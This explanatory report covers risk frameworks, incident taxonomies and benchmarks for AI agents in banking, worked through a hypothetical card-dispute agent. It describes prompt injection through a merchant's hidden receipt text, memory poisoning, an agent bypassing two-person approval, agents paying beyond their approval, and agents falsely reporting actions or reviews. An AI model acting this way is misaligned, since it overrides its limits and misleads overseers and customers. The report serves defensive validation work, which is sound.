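On 19 February 2026, the US Treasury released the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework (FS AI RMF). The industry had a large part in writing it. American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks* names the Cyber Risk Institute, a nonprofit coalition of financial institutions and trade associations, as co-author. According to KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026), more than 100 financial firms and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, took part. KPMG contributed to the framework and sells help with adopting it, so its account is well informed but not neutral.

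The framework is not binding, but ZwillGen's *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026) says it is likely to become a reference in examinations, audits and contract negotiations.

The drafters adapted NIST's general AI framework, which sorts the work of managing AI into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. They placed 230 control objectives, or statements of what a bank should achieve, under these functions. One objective is to identify the laws that apply to AI and build them into the bank's policies and procedures.

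The framework has four parts. A bank starts with the first, a questionnaire about how far it has adopted AI. The answers determine which rows of the second part, the risk and control matrix, apply to the bank. Each row links a control objective to a risk and includes advice on carrying out the objective. The third part is a guidebook with instructions. The fourth, a reference guide, gives five example controls for each objective and four examples of evidence that would show the controls work.

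The questionnaire covers six subjects, including business impact, use of outside vendors and the sensitivity of the data. The bank's answers place it in one of four stages. At the Initial stage, only 21 of the 230 control objectives apply. At the Minimal stage, AI does non-critical work and does not deal with customers or handle sensitive data. At the Evolving stage, it influences some outcomes but not critical decisions. At the Embedded stage, AI may make autonomous decisions with sensitive data, and all 230 apply.

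These stages describe the whole bank, so a bank whose only AI is a dispute agent is hard to classify. The agent reads card transactions and pays customers without approval, which fits the Embedded stage. But the bank has no other AI and built none of its own, which fits the earlier stages. If the bank classified itself by how little AI it has, it could skip most of the controls for an agent that can pay out money. Going by the most demanding answer would be safer, but a small bank would then face 230 objectives for one agent. The OCC and MAS avoid this problem by rating each use of AI separately.

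The framework has no function or stage specific to agents, and autonomous decisions appear only in the description of its last stage. A bank therefore gets general objectives on subjects such as security and data quality, and must work out what they mean for tool calls. KPMG does describe the framework as a supplement to a bank's existing risk management, not a full catalog of risks. SR 11-7, one of the texts the framework draws on, was replaced two months after the framework was published.

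### OWASP's ten risks

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a nonprofit best known for its lists of common software weaknesses. It published a list for AI agents in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) credits the list to hundreds of contributors and an expert review board. The examples below apply its ten risks to the dispute agent.

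| Risk | How it could affect the dispute agent |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Text in a complaint steers the agent toward a fraudster's aim |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent credits the same charge twice |
| Identity and privilege abuse | The agent runs under a manager's login and approves its own larger credits |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A hacker has altered an outside currency converter that the agent uses |
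| Unexpected code execution | The agent runs a harmful script that came with an attachment |
| Memory and context poisoning | A false note about refund policy stays in the agent's memory and affects later cases |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | A program posing as the bank's fraud agent clears a suspicious claim |
| Cascading failures | One false fraud alert leads several agents to freeze accounts |
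| Human-agent trust exploitation | A confident but false summary persuades staff to approve a $3,000 credit |
| Rogue agents | The agent deletes case records and reports that they are intact |

OWASP sorts risks mainly by cause, but it defines some categories by the component affected (supply chain, memory and messages between agents) and cascading failures by how far the damage spreads. An incident can therefore fit more than one category, which is a serious problem for anyone counting incidents, though it matters little to an engineer looking for weaknesses.

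### Failures that the old practice had no name for

Most of the new ways agents can fail fall into five kinds. The first is wrong tool use, in which an agent picks the wrong tool from those it is permitted to use, or uses the right one at the wrong time or with the wrong details. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a journalist who asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs. The agent bought a dozen for about $31 and charged his card. Similarly, the dispute agent could open a dispute when a customer had only asked whether a charge looked wrong. A scorecard can't fail in this way because it has no tools. Tests of tool use can measure how often an agent makes these mistakes.

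An agent has excess permissions if it can do more than its job requires. The harm may come much later, when the agent makes a mistake or an attacker takes control. Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access. It bypassed a rule that two people must approve such changes and took an Amazon cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. In Kuehner-Hebert (2026), *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks*, Anjelica Dortch of a community bankers' association gives an example of sensible limits, in which a customer's own agent could move $100 a month from checking to savings but could not change the customer's address, email or password.

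A language model receives its instructions and data as one text, so an instruction hidden in the data, such as a sentence in a complaint, can change the agent's task. By contrast, when an applicant lies about income, a scorecard still applies the bank's formula to the false number. In June 2025 researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data without the user clicking on anything in the email. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) classes this as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer.

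Errors can also build up over steps. If the dispute agent takes ten steps per case and gets each one right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, about 90% of cases will be free of mistakes and about 1,900 of the 20,000 monthly cases will have at least one. In practice, a later step may catch an earlier mistake or build on it. If the agent misreads a date at the start, it can look up the wrong transaction, apply the right policy to it and write a consistent letter, so someone who only checks each step against the one before would miss the error.

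Failures between agents occur when one agent passes on a bad result, or when an attacker forges or alters the agents' messages. Suppose a bank's fraud agent flags customers who file many disputes, and its dispute agent refuses claims from flagged customers. If the dispute agent refuses an honest customer's claim, the customer will probably file again, which makes the flag look more justified. Each agent follows its instructions, so a validator who tested them separately might approve both.

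### Sorting risks by level

Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, propose a system of controls for failures that nobody can see by looking at a single agent. Their example is spoofing, in which a trader tries to move the price by placing orders they don't intend to complete. In earlier simulations, a trading agent told only to maximize profit could learn to spoof if it was able to place and cancel orders.

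One proposal would put controls at four levels. Software beside each agent would block bad behavior within milliseconds. Software for the whole firm would combine data from all its agents and could detect spoofing that several agents carry out together. Regulators would run their own programs to look for patterns across firms, and independent auditors would check the rest.

Dividing controls by level shows who could notice a problem. A bank can see that its own agents are all selling the same bond, but not that agents at five other banks are selling it too. The proposal's list of risks is less orderly because it mixes causes, such as poor data, with harms, such as discrimination.

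The proposal is also largely untested. Its abstract describes a case study in which layered controls stop harmful behavior in real time, but the case study only explains where methods from earlier simulations might fit. Those methods reduced spoofing in the simulations, which provides some support for the lowest level but very little for the other three.

### A merchant's hidden text under all three schemes

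Suppose a dishonest merchant has 40 accomplices, each of whom pays the merchant $480 by card and then claims to have been charged twice. The merchant adds a receipt to each dispute file, on which it has written in tiny print that the duplicate is confirmed and that the dispute agent should credit the customer and close the case. The agent obeys and pays out $19,200 in total, with every credit below the $500 limit. The bank would normally recover the money from the merchant, but by then the merchant has disappeared.

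OWASP's list leads most directly to a control. Under that list, the event is a goal hijack because the merchant's text redirected the agent. That suggests keeping such text away from the agent, for instance by having a separate program extract only the date and amount from each receipt. The event is also tool misuse because the agent used the payment tool unsafely but within its permissions. That suggests having the payment software check the card records for two matching charges before it releases a credit for a duplicate. The second control is better because it works however the merchant words the text.

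For the same reason, the event would get two labels under OWASP's list, and might get a third, memory poisoning, if the agent kept a note from the receipt and used it in later cases. Such overlap is normal. When Kumar and colleagues applied the list to 451 recorded events, they assigned 964 labels, and 350 of the events received more than one. A bank that added up the labels for its board would report more than twice as many failures as had occurred. It should count events and use the labels only for searching. If it needs totals by label that sum to the number of events, it can use each event's dominant mechanism, which the registry lists first.

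In the FS AI RMF, each control objective has a main principle from NIST, a quality that AI should have, such as being "secure and resilient" or "valid and reliable". The merchant's trick violates both, because the agent was not secure and its decisions were not reliable. These labels describe only the harm, so to find a control, the bank has to use the matrix to find the relevant objectives and then look up the examples in the reference guide. The labels also make it possible to count the event twice, if the security department reports it as an attack and the card department reports it as 40 wrong credits.

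*The Agentic Regulator* is best at showing where somebody could have caught the fraud. Kurshan and colleagues assign the detection of hidden instructions to the software beside each agent. If it missed them, the firm's software could flag 40 credits linked to one new merchant, and a regulator could notice the same merchant at several banks. But sorting problems by level would not reveal that the bank's payment software failed to check for a second charge.

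A bank could reasonably use OWASP's list to find weaknesses, levels to decide who watches for them, and the Treasury's framework to check that somebody is responsible for the work.

### Expert opinion and recorded incidents

All three schemes rest mainly on expert judgment. OWASP has done the most to link its risks to events. Its launch statement named a specific example for six of the ten risks, but not for privilege abuse, communication between agents, cascading failures or misplaced human trust. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) later illustrated these four without naming a real event, for example with a false alert that leads a chain of defense agents to shut down a network. Failures between agents are therefore plausible but less well documented than hidden instructions.

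Experts' rankings of risks may also differ from rankings based on incidents. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, tested OWASP's older list, which covers language model applications in general. They compared the votes of about 29 practitioners with a ranking based on 6,639 incidents. Agreement was weak, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.20, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The uncertainty range included 0.

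The two rankings should differ somewhat, because the experts rated importance while the incident ranking measured frequency. A rare failure that could ruin a bank should rank high for importance and low for frequency. The incident ranking was also unreliable, since language models had sorted the incidents and, in the worst category, only 13% of their labels were correct. Still, the low agreement is a reason not to treat a risk's position in an expert ranking as a measure of how often it happens.

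Incident records also suggest that a security list could draw too much attention to attackers. Of the 487 records in the registry compiled by Kumar and colleagues, 92 are failures with no attacker, and 87 of those caused real harm. Another 285 are vulnerabilities that researchers reported or demonstrated, and only five of those caused real harm. Some of this difference arises because harmless accidents rarely make the news, but researchers often publish papers on harmless demonstrations. Still, a bank that tested its dispute agent only against fraudsters would miss the failures that happen without one. Kumar and colleagues' employer sells security products for agents, so it had no commercial reason to play down attacks.

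Wang and colleagues sorted 695 incidents by what went wrong between the agent and the people dealing with it. One of their twelve categories, with 261 incidents, covers agents that went beyond what the user had asked for. Every category occurred both when a person took part in every step and when the agent worked largely alone, so closer supervision doesn't make any of them irrelevant. But the incidents came from public databases that rely heavily on press reports, which will not include a wrong credit that a bank quietly reverses.

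### Whether two people classify a failure alike

If two employees put the same failure in different categories, the bank's totals will partly reflect who filled in the form. Researchers have tested how consistently people apply several other schemes, with mixed results. In Wang and colleagues' study, two team members separately classified 139 incidents, and their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 across the categories. That is high, but the same two people had refined the definitions over more than sixteen rounds, and newcomers would probably agree less.

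Classifying how an agent failed seems to be harder than identifying the source of the risk or the resulting harm. In *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students labeled 50 unsafe agent runs. On average, their labels matched the reference answers about 85% of the time for source and for harm, but only 67% for type of failure. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports a similar problem with controls. Its coders agreed fairly well on the type of attack (kappa 0.75), but much less on what a safeguard should apply to (0.37). A bank should therefore be wary of choosing a control from a category label alone.

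Clear rules can help people classify failures consistently. *AgentRx* (2026) describes categories that do not overlap, with yes-or-no questions to separate them. One question is whether the agent departed from a correct plan or made a wrong one. Three people who used these rules on 30 agent runs agreed almost perfectly. The sample is small, and forcing each failure into one category would hide the fact that the merchant's trick required both an agent that was easy to deceive and a weak payment check.

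None of these studies tested the three schemes compared here. Kumar and colleagues had a second person review their records, but that person could see the existing labels, so they reported no agreement figure. For 175 of the records, the OWASP labels came only from fixed rules. A bank can run its own test in a day or two by having one person in the card department and one in security separately classify the same 50 past failures. If they disagree on 20, the bank needs clearer definitions before it reports totals by category to its board.

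## Testing whether an agent uses its tools correctly

Validators can test tool use more directly than most other agent behavior, because they can log every tool call and often know in advance which calls are right. They give the agent a task in a copy of the bank's systems and check what it did. The table lists six checks and how the dispute agent might fail each one.

| Check | Possible failure |
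|---|---|
| Right tool | The agent closes a case that it should hand to staff |
| Right arguments (the details in a tool call) | It credits $48 instead of $84 |
| Right order | It writes that the money has been returned before the payment software accepts the credit |
| Obedience to policy | It credits a customer whose claim the policy excludes |
| Final state of the database | It posts the credit but leaves the case open |
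| No forbidden action on the way | It looks up another customer's transactions |

Many tests mainly check the final state of the database, because a program can instantly compare it with the expected state, and the agent can take any reasonable route to get there. But looking up another customer's transactions doesn't change the database, so testers also have to search the log of tool calls for forbidden actions.

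### The tau-bench family

The best-known tests of this kind come from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 set at an airline. A language model plays the customer and follows instructions that the agent can't see. The agent has a written policy and a set of tools, and it has to ask the customer questions to find out what they want.

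In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If only the return or the exchange is possible, the customer prefers whichever saves more money, and wants to know how much each would save. Yao and colleagues wrote the instructions so that only one outcome is correct. When the conversation ends, a program checks that the database shows the return of the bottle and no other change, and that the agent's messages contain 54.04 and 41.64. The agent must pass both checks to pass the task.

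GPT-4o, the best model in the 2024 tests, passed 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Of 36 sampled failures on shop tasks, over half involved wrong tool arguments or wrong information, about a quarter involved a wrong decision under the policy, and in the rest the agent completed only part of a request.

Yao and colleagues also removed the written policy from the agent's instructions. Its score on the airline tasks fell from 33% to 11%, but its score on the shop tasks fell only from 61% to 57%, which suggests that the agent had been relying on common sense in the shop. A bank can run the same experiment. If the dispute agent scores just as well without the dispute policy, the test is a poor measure of whether it obeys that policy.

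*τ²-Bench* (2025) let the simulated customer use tools too, as in technical support, where the caller has to change settings on a phone. It also separately checked the database, the agent's actions and what the agent tells the customer. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* (2026) added voice calls and a banking domain.

The banking domain in *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) has 97 tasks and 698 documents on products and procedures. The agent can learn of 51 of its tools only from these documents. An average task requires information from about 19 documents and nine or ten tool calls. In one task, a customer disputes a transaction and then asks for a higher credit limit. The bank's policy automatically rejects a higher limit while a dispute is pending, so the agent should request the higher limit first, but many agents follow the order in which the customer asked. In another task, the system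 shows that a dispute is still under review, but the customer claims that all disputes have been approved and asks for the credits. Many agents grant them without checking, and the dispute agent could easily make the same mistake.

The best model passed 25.5% of the banking tasks in March 2026. A later post, Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, reported 37.4% for GPT-5.5. By early December, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* listed Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%, with Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 less than a point behind. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, runs the test itself, so some of the latest rise may come from a different setup. On the older domains, leading models routinely pass more than 80% of tasks. Difficulty finding documents explains only part of this gap. When Shi and colleagues gave each model exactly the documents it needed, the best score was only 39.7%.

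These scores don't estimate how often a real bank's agent would fail, because the designers steered many conversations toward awkward cases and most disputed card payments are probably simpler. The types of failure are more useful to a bank than the scores. For example, Sierra reports that many models take the required actions correctly and then take others that nobody asked for, such as filing a fraud dispute along with an order for a replacement card. A validator could count these extra actions separately.

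### Fifty tasks at two simulated banks

*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four recent models on work closer to a bank's back office. The 50 tasks include loan payoffs, supplier payments and refunds. In half of them the agent gets a single assignment, and in the rest it works with a simulated employee who supplies information, approves payments and sometimes changes the instructions. Programs check the agent's actions and the resulting records, while a language model judges matters such as whether a message to a customer is accurate. Each model attempted each task eight times, for 1,600 attempts in all.

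The models fully completed between 34% and 55% of the single assignments and between 36.5% and 44% of the longer interactions. They often made the right decision but did not finish the work. On the single assignments, the grader accepted the main decision in 574 attempts, but the agent did not complete the required actions in 173 of them.

Other failures would have cost customers money. One task required the agent to credit a customer for two returns and charge processing fees. In 27 of 32 attempts, the agent deducted the fees from the credits and then charged them again, which in most cases left the customer $344.20 short. In another task, the agent had to divide $40,000 among three partners. It paid out exactly $40,000 every time, but in 15 of 32 attempts one partner received $165 too much and the other two too little. A test that checked only the total would have passed all 32 attempts.

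Rupawalla also examined nine tasks in which the agent needed approval before paying. In 41 of the 255 attempts where it paid, it had no approval or paid a different amount from the one approved. In one attempt, the agent read that its revised request was still pending but transferred $51,800 anyway, when only $43,650 was authorized. The Grok 4.7 model made no such mistake in 67 attempts, but it did worse than the others on several other tasks. A bank can prevent this failure, whichever model it uses, by having the payment software reject any transfer that doesn't match a recorded approval.

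Rupawalla concludes that agents should not yet handle financial workflows unsupervised. The results support this conclusion for agents with broad access to payments and records, but less clearly for an agent with only a few tools and a limit built into the payment software. The test also has weaknesses. Language models, including some of those tested, helped to write the tasks, and both models that graded the attempts were among the four tested. The two graders agreed on about 98% of full passes, but they could have made the same mistakes.

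### Consistency over repeated attempts

An agent that passes a task once may fail it the next time. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that k attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged over the tasks.

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, the chance that k attempts all succeed is p^k. Testers don't know p, but they can estimate p^k by running the task n times and calculating the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes. If c of the n attempts succeed, that share is C(c,k)/C(n,k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. This estimate is unbiased because each group has probability p^k of containing only successes. Raising the observed success rate to the power k, which gives (c/n)^k, produces an estimate that is too high on average when n is small.

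Suppose the dispute agent passes a task in six of eight attempts and the testers want to estimate pass^4. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight attempts, and 15 of them contain only successes, so the estimate is 15/70, or 0.21. Raising the success rate to the fourth power, (6/8)^4, would give 0.32. The testers repeat the first calculation for each task and average the results.

Agents with the same average success rate can differ widely in consistency. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task, of 0.9^8, or 0.43. An agent that always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the other half also averages 90%, but its pass^8 is (1 + 0.8^8)/2, or 0.58. An agent that always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and always fails the rest has a pass^8 of 0.90. The average doesn't show these differences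 because it ignores how successes are distributed across tasks.

Each of these agents would make about 2,000 mistakes on 20,000 cases a month, but the bank's options for dealing with them would differ. If all the failures come from a tenth of the case types, validators can identify those types and send those cases to staff. If any case can fail one time in ten, routing by case type won't help, and two customers with identical complaints may get different answers.

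Rupawalla's results for the 25 single assignments show the same effect in real models.

| Model | Average pass rate | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed all eight times | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 38.5% | 19 | 0 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.0% | 17 | 6 | 24% |
| Grok 4.7 | 34.0% | 20 | 1 | 4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55.0% | 20 | 8 | 32% |

The average scores of Gemini and Opus differ by only 3.5 points, yet Opus passed six tasks on all eight attempts, while Gemini did not pass any task on all eight. With eight attempts per task, pass^8 is a crude measure because a single failure lowers a task's score from one to zero. More attempts would give a steadier figure. Rupawalla also points out that pass^k predicts future attempts only if they are independent and the setup stays the same, so a bank should measure it again after each update to the language model.

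### What a clean test proves

The calculation used to limit the disclosure rate after 3,000 clean letters works for any test. Suppose validators run the dispute agent on 300 disputes and find no failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The validators can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%, or 200 of the agent's cases a month. After n trials with no failures, the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3/n. One failure in the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%, or more than 300 cases a month.

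The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the agent's real work. If validators run each of 30 disputes ten times, the repeats show whether the agent handles those disputes consistently but provide no evidence about other kinds of dispute. If failures depend entirely on the type of case, the 300 runs provide no more evidence than 30 would, and the upper limit is about 9.5%, or 1,900 cases a month. Validators with time for 300 runs should therefore use 300 different disputes to estimate the failure rate, and repeat a smaller set to measure consistency.

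Even a random sample of 300 different disputes will usually miss the rare kinds. Suppose one dispute in 2,000 concerns the card of a customer who has died, so that the agent sees about ten a month. The sample has only a 14% chance of including one. Validators have to write or collect such cases on purpose, along with cases that involve planted instructions or customers who lie about earlier decisions. If the agent passes 300 varied disputes about the cards of customers who have died, validators can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1% of disputes of that kind.

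Validators should report these targeted results separately from results on ordinary cases. A test set full of attacks and rare cases will make the agent look worse than it is in ordinary use, and adding a few hundred easy disputes to it will hide the agent's failures on the hard ones.

### Faulty answer keys and leaked tests

A low score can result from errors in the test. Princeton University's leaderboard page *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports that 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known problems, such as wrong answer keys or contradictory policies. The highest accuracy on all 50 tasks is 58.8%, while *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists one agent at 83.1% on a version without the faulty tasks. A bank that chose a vendor by its score on all 50 tasks would be relying partly on errors in the test.

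*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) gives an example from τ²-bench. A customer canceled two reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights would cost. The agent correctly added $402 and $306 and answered $708. The answer key required 1,628, which included reservations the customer had just asked to cancel, so the agent failed.

Other faults let bad work pass. *Veritas* (2026) reports that on 24 airline tasks in τ²-bench, an agent that does nothing passes the database comparison, because the correct response leaves the database unchanged. On 33 other tasks, the official checks reject an agent that does nothing, but they accept at least one slightly wrong solution. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) had already noted that some tasks in the original τ-bench had empty answer keys.

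An agent can also breach policy and still reach the correct final state. Yao and colleagues warned in 2024 that an agent could return an item without asking the customer to confirm and still pass. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) reviewed 63 airline runs by the model Mistral-Large-3 that had received full marks but that a language-model judge had flagged. It confirmed that the agent had broken the rules or misinformed the customer in 60 of them. In one, the agent had offered a $100 certificate to a customer who wasn't eligible. If the dispute agent promised a refund it could not grant, a database check would not detect that either.

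The software that runs a test can also be faulty. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose scoring code reset the database to work out the correct answer and never restored it. The benchmark's own agent was unaffected, but other testing software read the database again after the reset and therefore graded the wrong state. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) reports scoring errors large enough to change agents' leaderboard rankings, and the maintainers of the Princeton leaderboard confirmed three of the findings about their data.

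A bank can catch many such faults with little effort by running its test on an agent that does nothing and on solutions it has deliberately made wrong, such as one that pays the right credit to the wrong account. If any of these pass, the test is missing a check. The bank can also ask someone who didn't write the tasks to solve them by hand, as Shi and colleagues did with two reviewers.

Models may have learned a published test in training, and an agent's builders can also give the agent the test's answers by accident. *TAU-bench Airline* explains that the Princeton leaderboard removed one agent's results in December 2025 because a file of examples given to the agent contained tasks from the test. Rupawalla keeps the Bank-World tasks private for this reason. Outsiders therefore can't check the answers, whereas audits by Amazon and others led Sierra to correct the public τ-bench tasks. A bank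 that builds a test from its own closed disputes can keep it from vendors and still have its auditors examine it. Keeping a test private doesn't stop a model from detecting that it is being tested.

### Simulated customers and real ones

Simulated customers usually follow their instructions. Shi and colleagues had people check 194 conversations from the banking test and found only four in which the simulated customer made an error that would make a correct agent fail. It is less clear whether they behave like real customers.

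In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in four countries play the customer in 18 of the τ-bench shop tasks. The agent, which ran on GPT-4o, had failed each of the hardest tasks in all five attempts with simulated customers, but it succeeded in 31% of attempts at those tasks with Americans. Some of that gap is probably luck, because an agent can fail five times in a row at a task it sometimes completes. On tasks of moderate difficulty, the agent did better with simulated customers, succeeding 60% of the time compared with 39% with Americans.

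The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39%) than with speakers of Standard American English (51%). Among speakers of African American Vernacular English, its success rate was lowest for people aged 55 and over. GPT-4o is an old model, so the size of the gap may have changed. But a bank that tests its dispute agent only with simulated customers who write standard English can't find out whether the agent rejects more valid claims from some customers because of how they write.

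Changing the simulated customer can change the score even if the agent stays the same. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 shop tasks and tried four language models as the customer. The success rate ranged from 67% to 76%. A bank that compares two versions of its agent should therefore use the same simulated customer for both.

Real customers also write much less than simulated ones. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated conversations with real ones at Nubank, a digital bank based in Brazil. The customer wrote no more than 50 words in total in 89% of the real conversations, compared with 22% of the simulated ones. An agent tested on long, clear complaints may do worse when a customer writes only "charged twice??". Validators can reduce this problem by testing with the exact wording of past complaints.

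### Whether test scores predict results in use

Few organizations can say how well their tests predict live results. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 75% of the teams in its case studies had no fixed set of test tasks with expected answers. They relied instead on user feedback, monitoring and live comparisons between versions. Nubank has published some of the best evidence from a bank, though its own employees wrote both studies, the second with two employees of the company that makes the simulator.

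*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) compares test results with customer satisfaction for successive versions of an agent that handles card deliveries. Versions that failed less often in testing had higher satisfaction scores, measured as the share of enthusiastic customers minus the share of unhappy ones. The two best versions cut the failure rate by 20 to 25 points and scored 37 points higher on satisfaction than the first version. But the first version could only look up information and transfer customers to staff, while later versions could also do things such as replace a card. These new abilities may have improved both measures, so the result is weaker evidence that the test can tell two similar versions apart.

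Alcobaça and colleagues used language models to grade four versions of the same agent on 250 simulated and 1,000 real conversations per version. The correlation between the simulated and real scores was 0.74. The simulated scores ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two. Four versions are too few to show much, since a random ranking would match the real one at least this well one time in six. A simpler simulator did much worse and ranked the best version last.

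After a new version of a broader card agent did better than the older one in simulation, Nubank compared the two on real customers. With the new version, the share of customers who finished without asking for a person rose by 4.9 points and satisfaction by 36.7. This is good evidence that simulation can help developers find improvements.

The two studies are weaker evidence that simulation can find dangerous errors. A customer who receives an undeserved credit will probably be satisfied and won't ask to speak to a person. Neither study reports whether test scores predicted wrong payments or disclosures of private data. The simulations used invented responses in place of the bank's real systems for any action that would change a record, so the tests could not show what those systems would have done.

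A bank also has little reason to assume that the agent with the best average score on a public test will be the best for its own work. Patel (2026) argues in *Beyond Static Leaderboards* that rankings by average score don't carry over to new settings, and proposes judging rankings by how well they predict rankings on unseen tasks. A bank can do something similar by recording each agent version's test score and later comparing it with the error rate that staff find in a random sample of live cases. This applies outcomes analysis to the test instead of the agent. If several versions do well in testing and badly in use, the validators need a new test.

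### Releasing an agent in stages

Because tests leave so much uncertain, a bank can begin by giving a new agent only a small share of its real cases. *CARE* (2026) describes how to check a new version of a customer-service agent in stages. The new version first handles simulated cases, and reviewers inspect each decision in the recorded runs. It then handles part of the live traffic while the current version handles the rest. The company compares customer satisfaction between the two versions over the same period and tracks how many cases each passes to staff, although passing a case on is sometimes correct.

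Nubank started each new version of its card delivery agent on 1% of traffic. For the dispute agent, that would be 200 cases a month. If every case ended in a wrong credit of $500, the bank would pay out $100,000 a month, compared with $10 million at full volume. At 20 minutes a case, staff could recheck all 200 in about 67 hours. The bank should choose the cases at random, because if the agent handled only simple disputes, the bank would not learn whether it can handle the others.

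Staged release limits the harm from errors that testing missed, but it is slow to reveal rare ones. Suppose one letter in a thousand discloses another customer's transactions. If the agent handles 1% of traffic, or 200 letters a month, the chance that at least one letter in the first month contains this error is 18%. At 5%, or 1,000 letters, the chance is 63%. A month without a known disclosure at 1% is therefore a weak reason to move straight to full volume, and the bank should increase the share in steps.

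The stopping thresholds the bank set before launch apply at every stage. If the new version crosses one, staff can move its cases back to the previous version the same day, as long as the vendor still offers the language model the previous version runs on.

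## Testing for hallucination in financial work

An agent can make every tool call correctly and still tell the customer something false. A hallucination is a claim stated as fact that is not supported by the source material or by real-world facts. The term covers several kinds of error, and a test that catches one can miss the others.

### Five errors under one name

If the dispute agent writes to the customer whose hotel charged her $84 twice, the letter could be wrong in at least five ways.

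| Error | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim the source does not support | The hotel has admitted its mistake, although nothing in the case file shows this | The case file |
| Claim that is false in the world | She has 60 days to appeal, as in the policy document, but the bank has since changed the limit to 90 | The current rule |
| Invented citation | The credit follows section 9 of a policy that has eight sections | The policy |
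| Wrong calculation from right figures | Her credits of $84 and $40 add up to $134 | Redoing the sum |
| False report of an action | The bank has credited $84, although the payment software rejected the request | The payment log |

A validator who compares the letter only with the documents the agent retrieved would accept the 60-day deadline, because the policy document supports it. An unsupported claim can also be true. For example, the hotel may have admitted its mistake by phone. Most published tests measure whether the documents support a claim, because testers have the documents and often can't establish the truth.

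When an agent acts on its own output, the most dangerous error is probably reporting an action it did not take, because the agent closes the case, the customer stops asking, and nobody checks whether the action happened. An invented or miscalculated figure is the next most dangerous, because the agent may use it in a payment. An invented citation is embarrassing, but it usually doesn't affect the agent's later actions.

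### False reports and invented values

When AI agents fail a task, they often claim to have done something they did not do. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 customer-service runs from τ²-bench by models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The agent made a false claim of this kind in 45% of the failed airline runs and 47% of the failed shop runs, or about one in ten of all runs in those two settings. In technical support, it did so in only 3% of failed runs, perhaps because the simulated customer could check the phone. Only one setting allowed such a check, so other differences between the settings could also explain the gap.

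Language models were poor at spotting these false reports. Advani tested five as judges, and none scored above 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even with the full task specification. Confident closing messages misled the models. For the dispute agent, the bank can instead use ordinary software to hold back any letter that mentions a credit missing from the payment log.

Agents also invent values when a lookup fails. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked a model for facts such as an account balance, using a tool set up to return nothing usable. In their main test of 688 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a false value or a false excuse in 14.1% of cases. This happened 45.3% of the time when the tool reported success but had blanked out the value, and never when the tool reported an error. Adding one sentence that required the model to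 state, before answering, whether the lookup had succeeded cut the overall rate to 0.87%. Gemini 2.5 Flash is an old model, but the sentence takes almost no effort to add. A bank can also make its databases return an explicit error whenever they have no usable value.

Newer models still misreport how much work they have done. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, on reviewing sets of files. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, although reading a single line was enough for a file to count as opened. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent claimed a full review or did not disclose the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. The files were mostly software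 and planning documents, but a bank that uses an agent to check loan files faces the same risk. The bank should take the list of files read from the log of tool calls, not from the agent's report.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures that users described online, found that 10.3% of the reports concerned agents misreporting their actions, but only 0.8% concerned misreported references. This may be partly because people notice an unfinished job more easily than a bad citation.

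### Experiments on company filings

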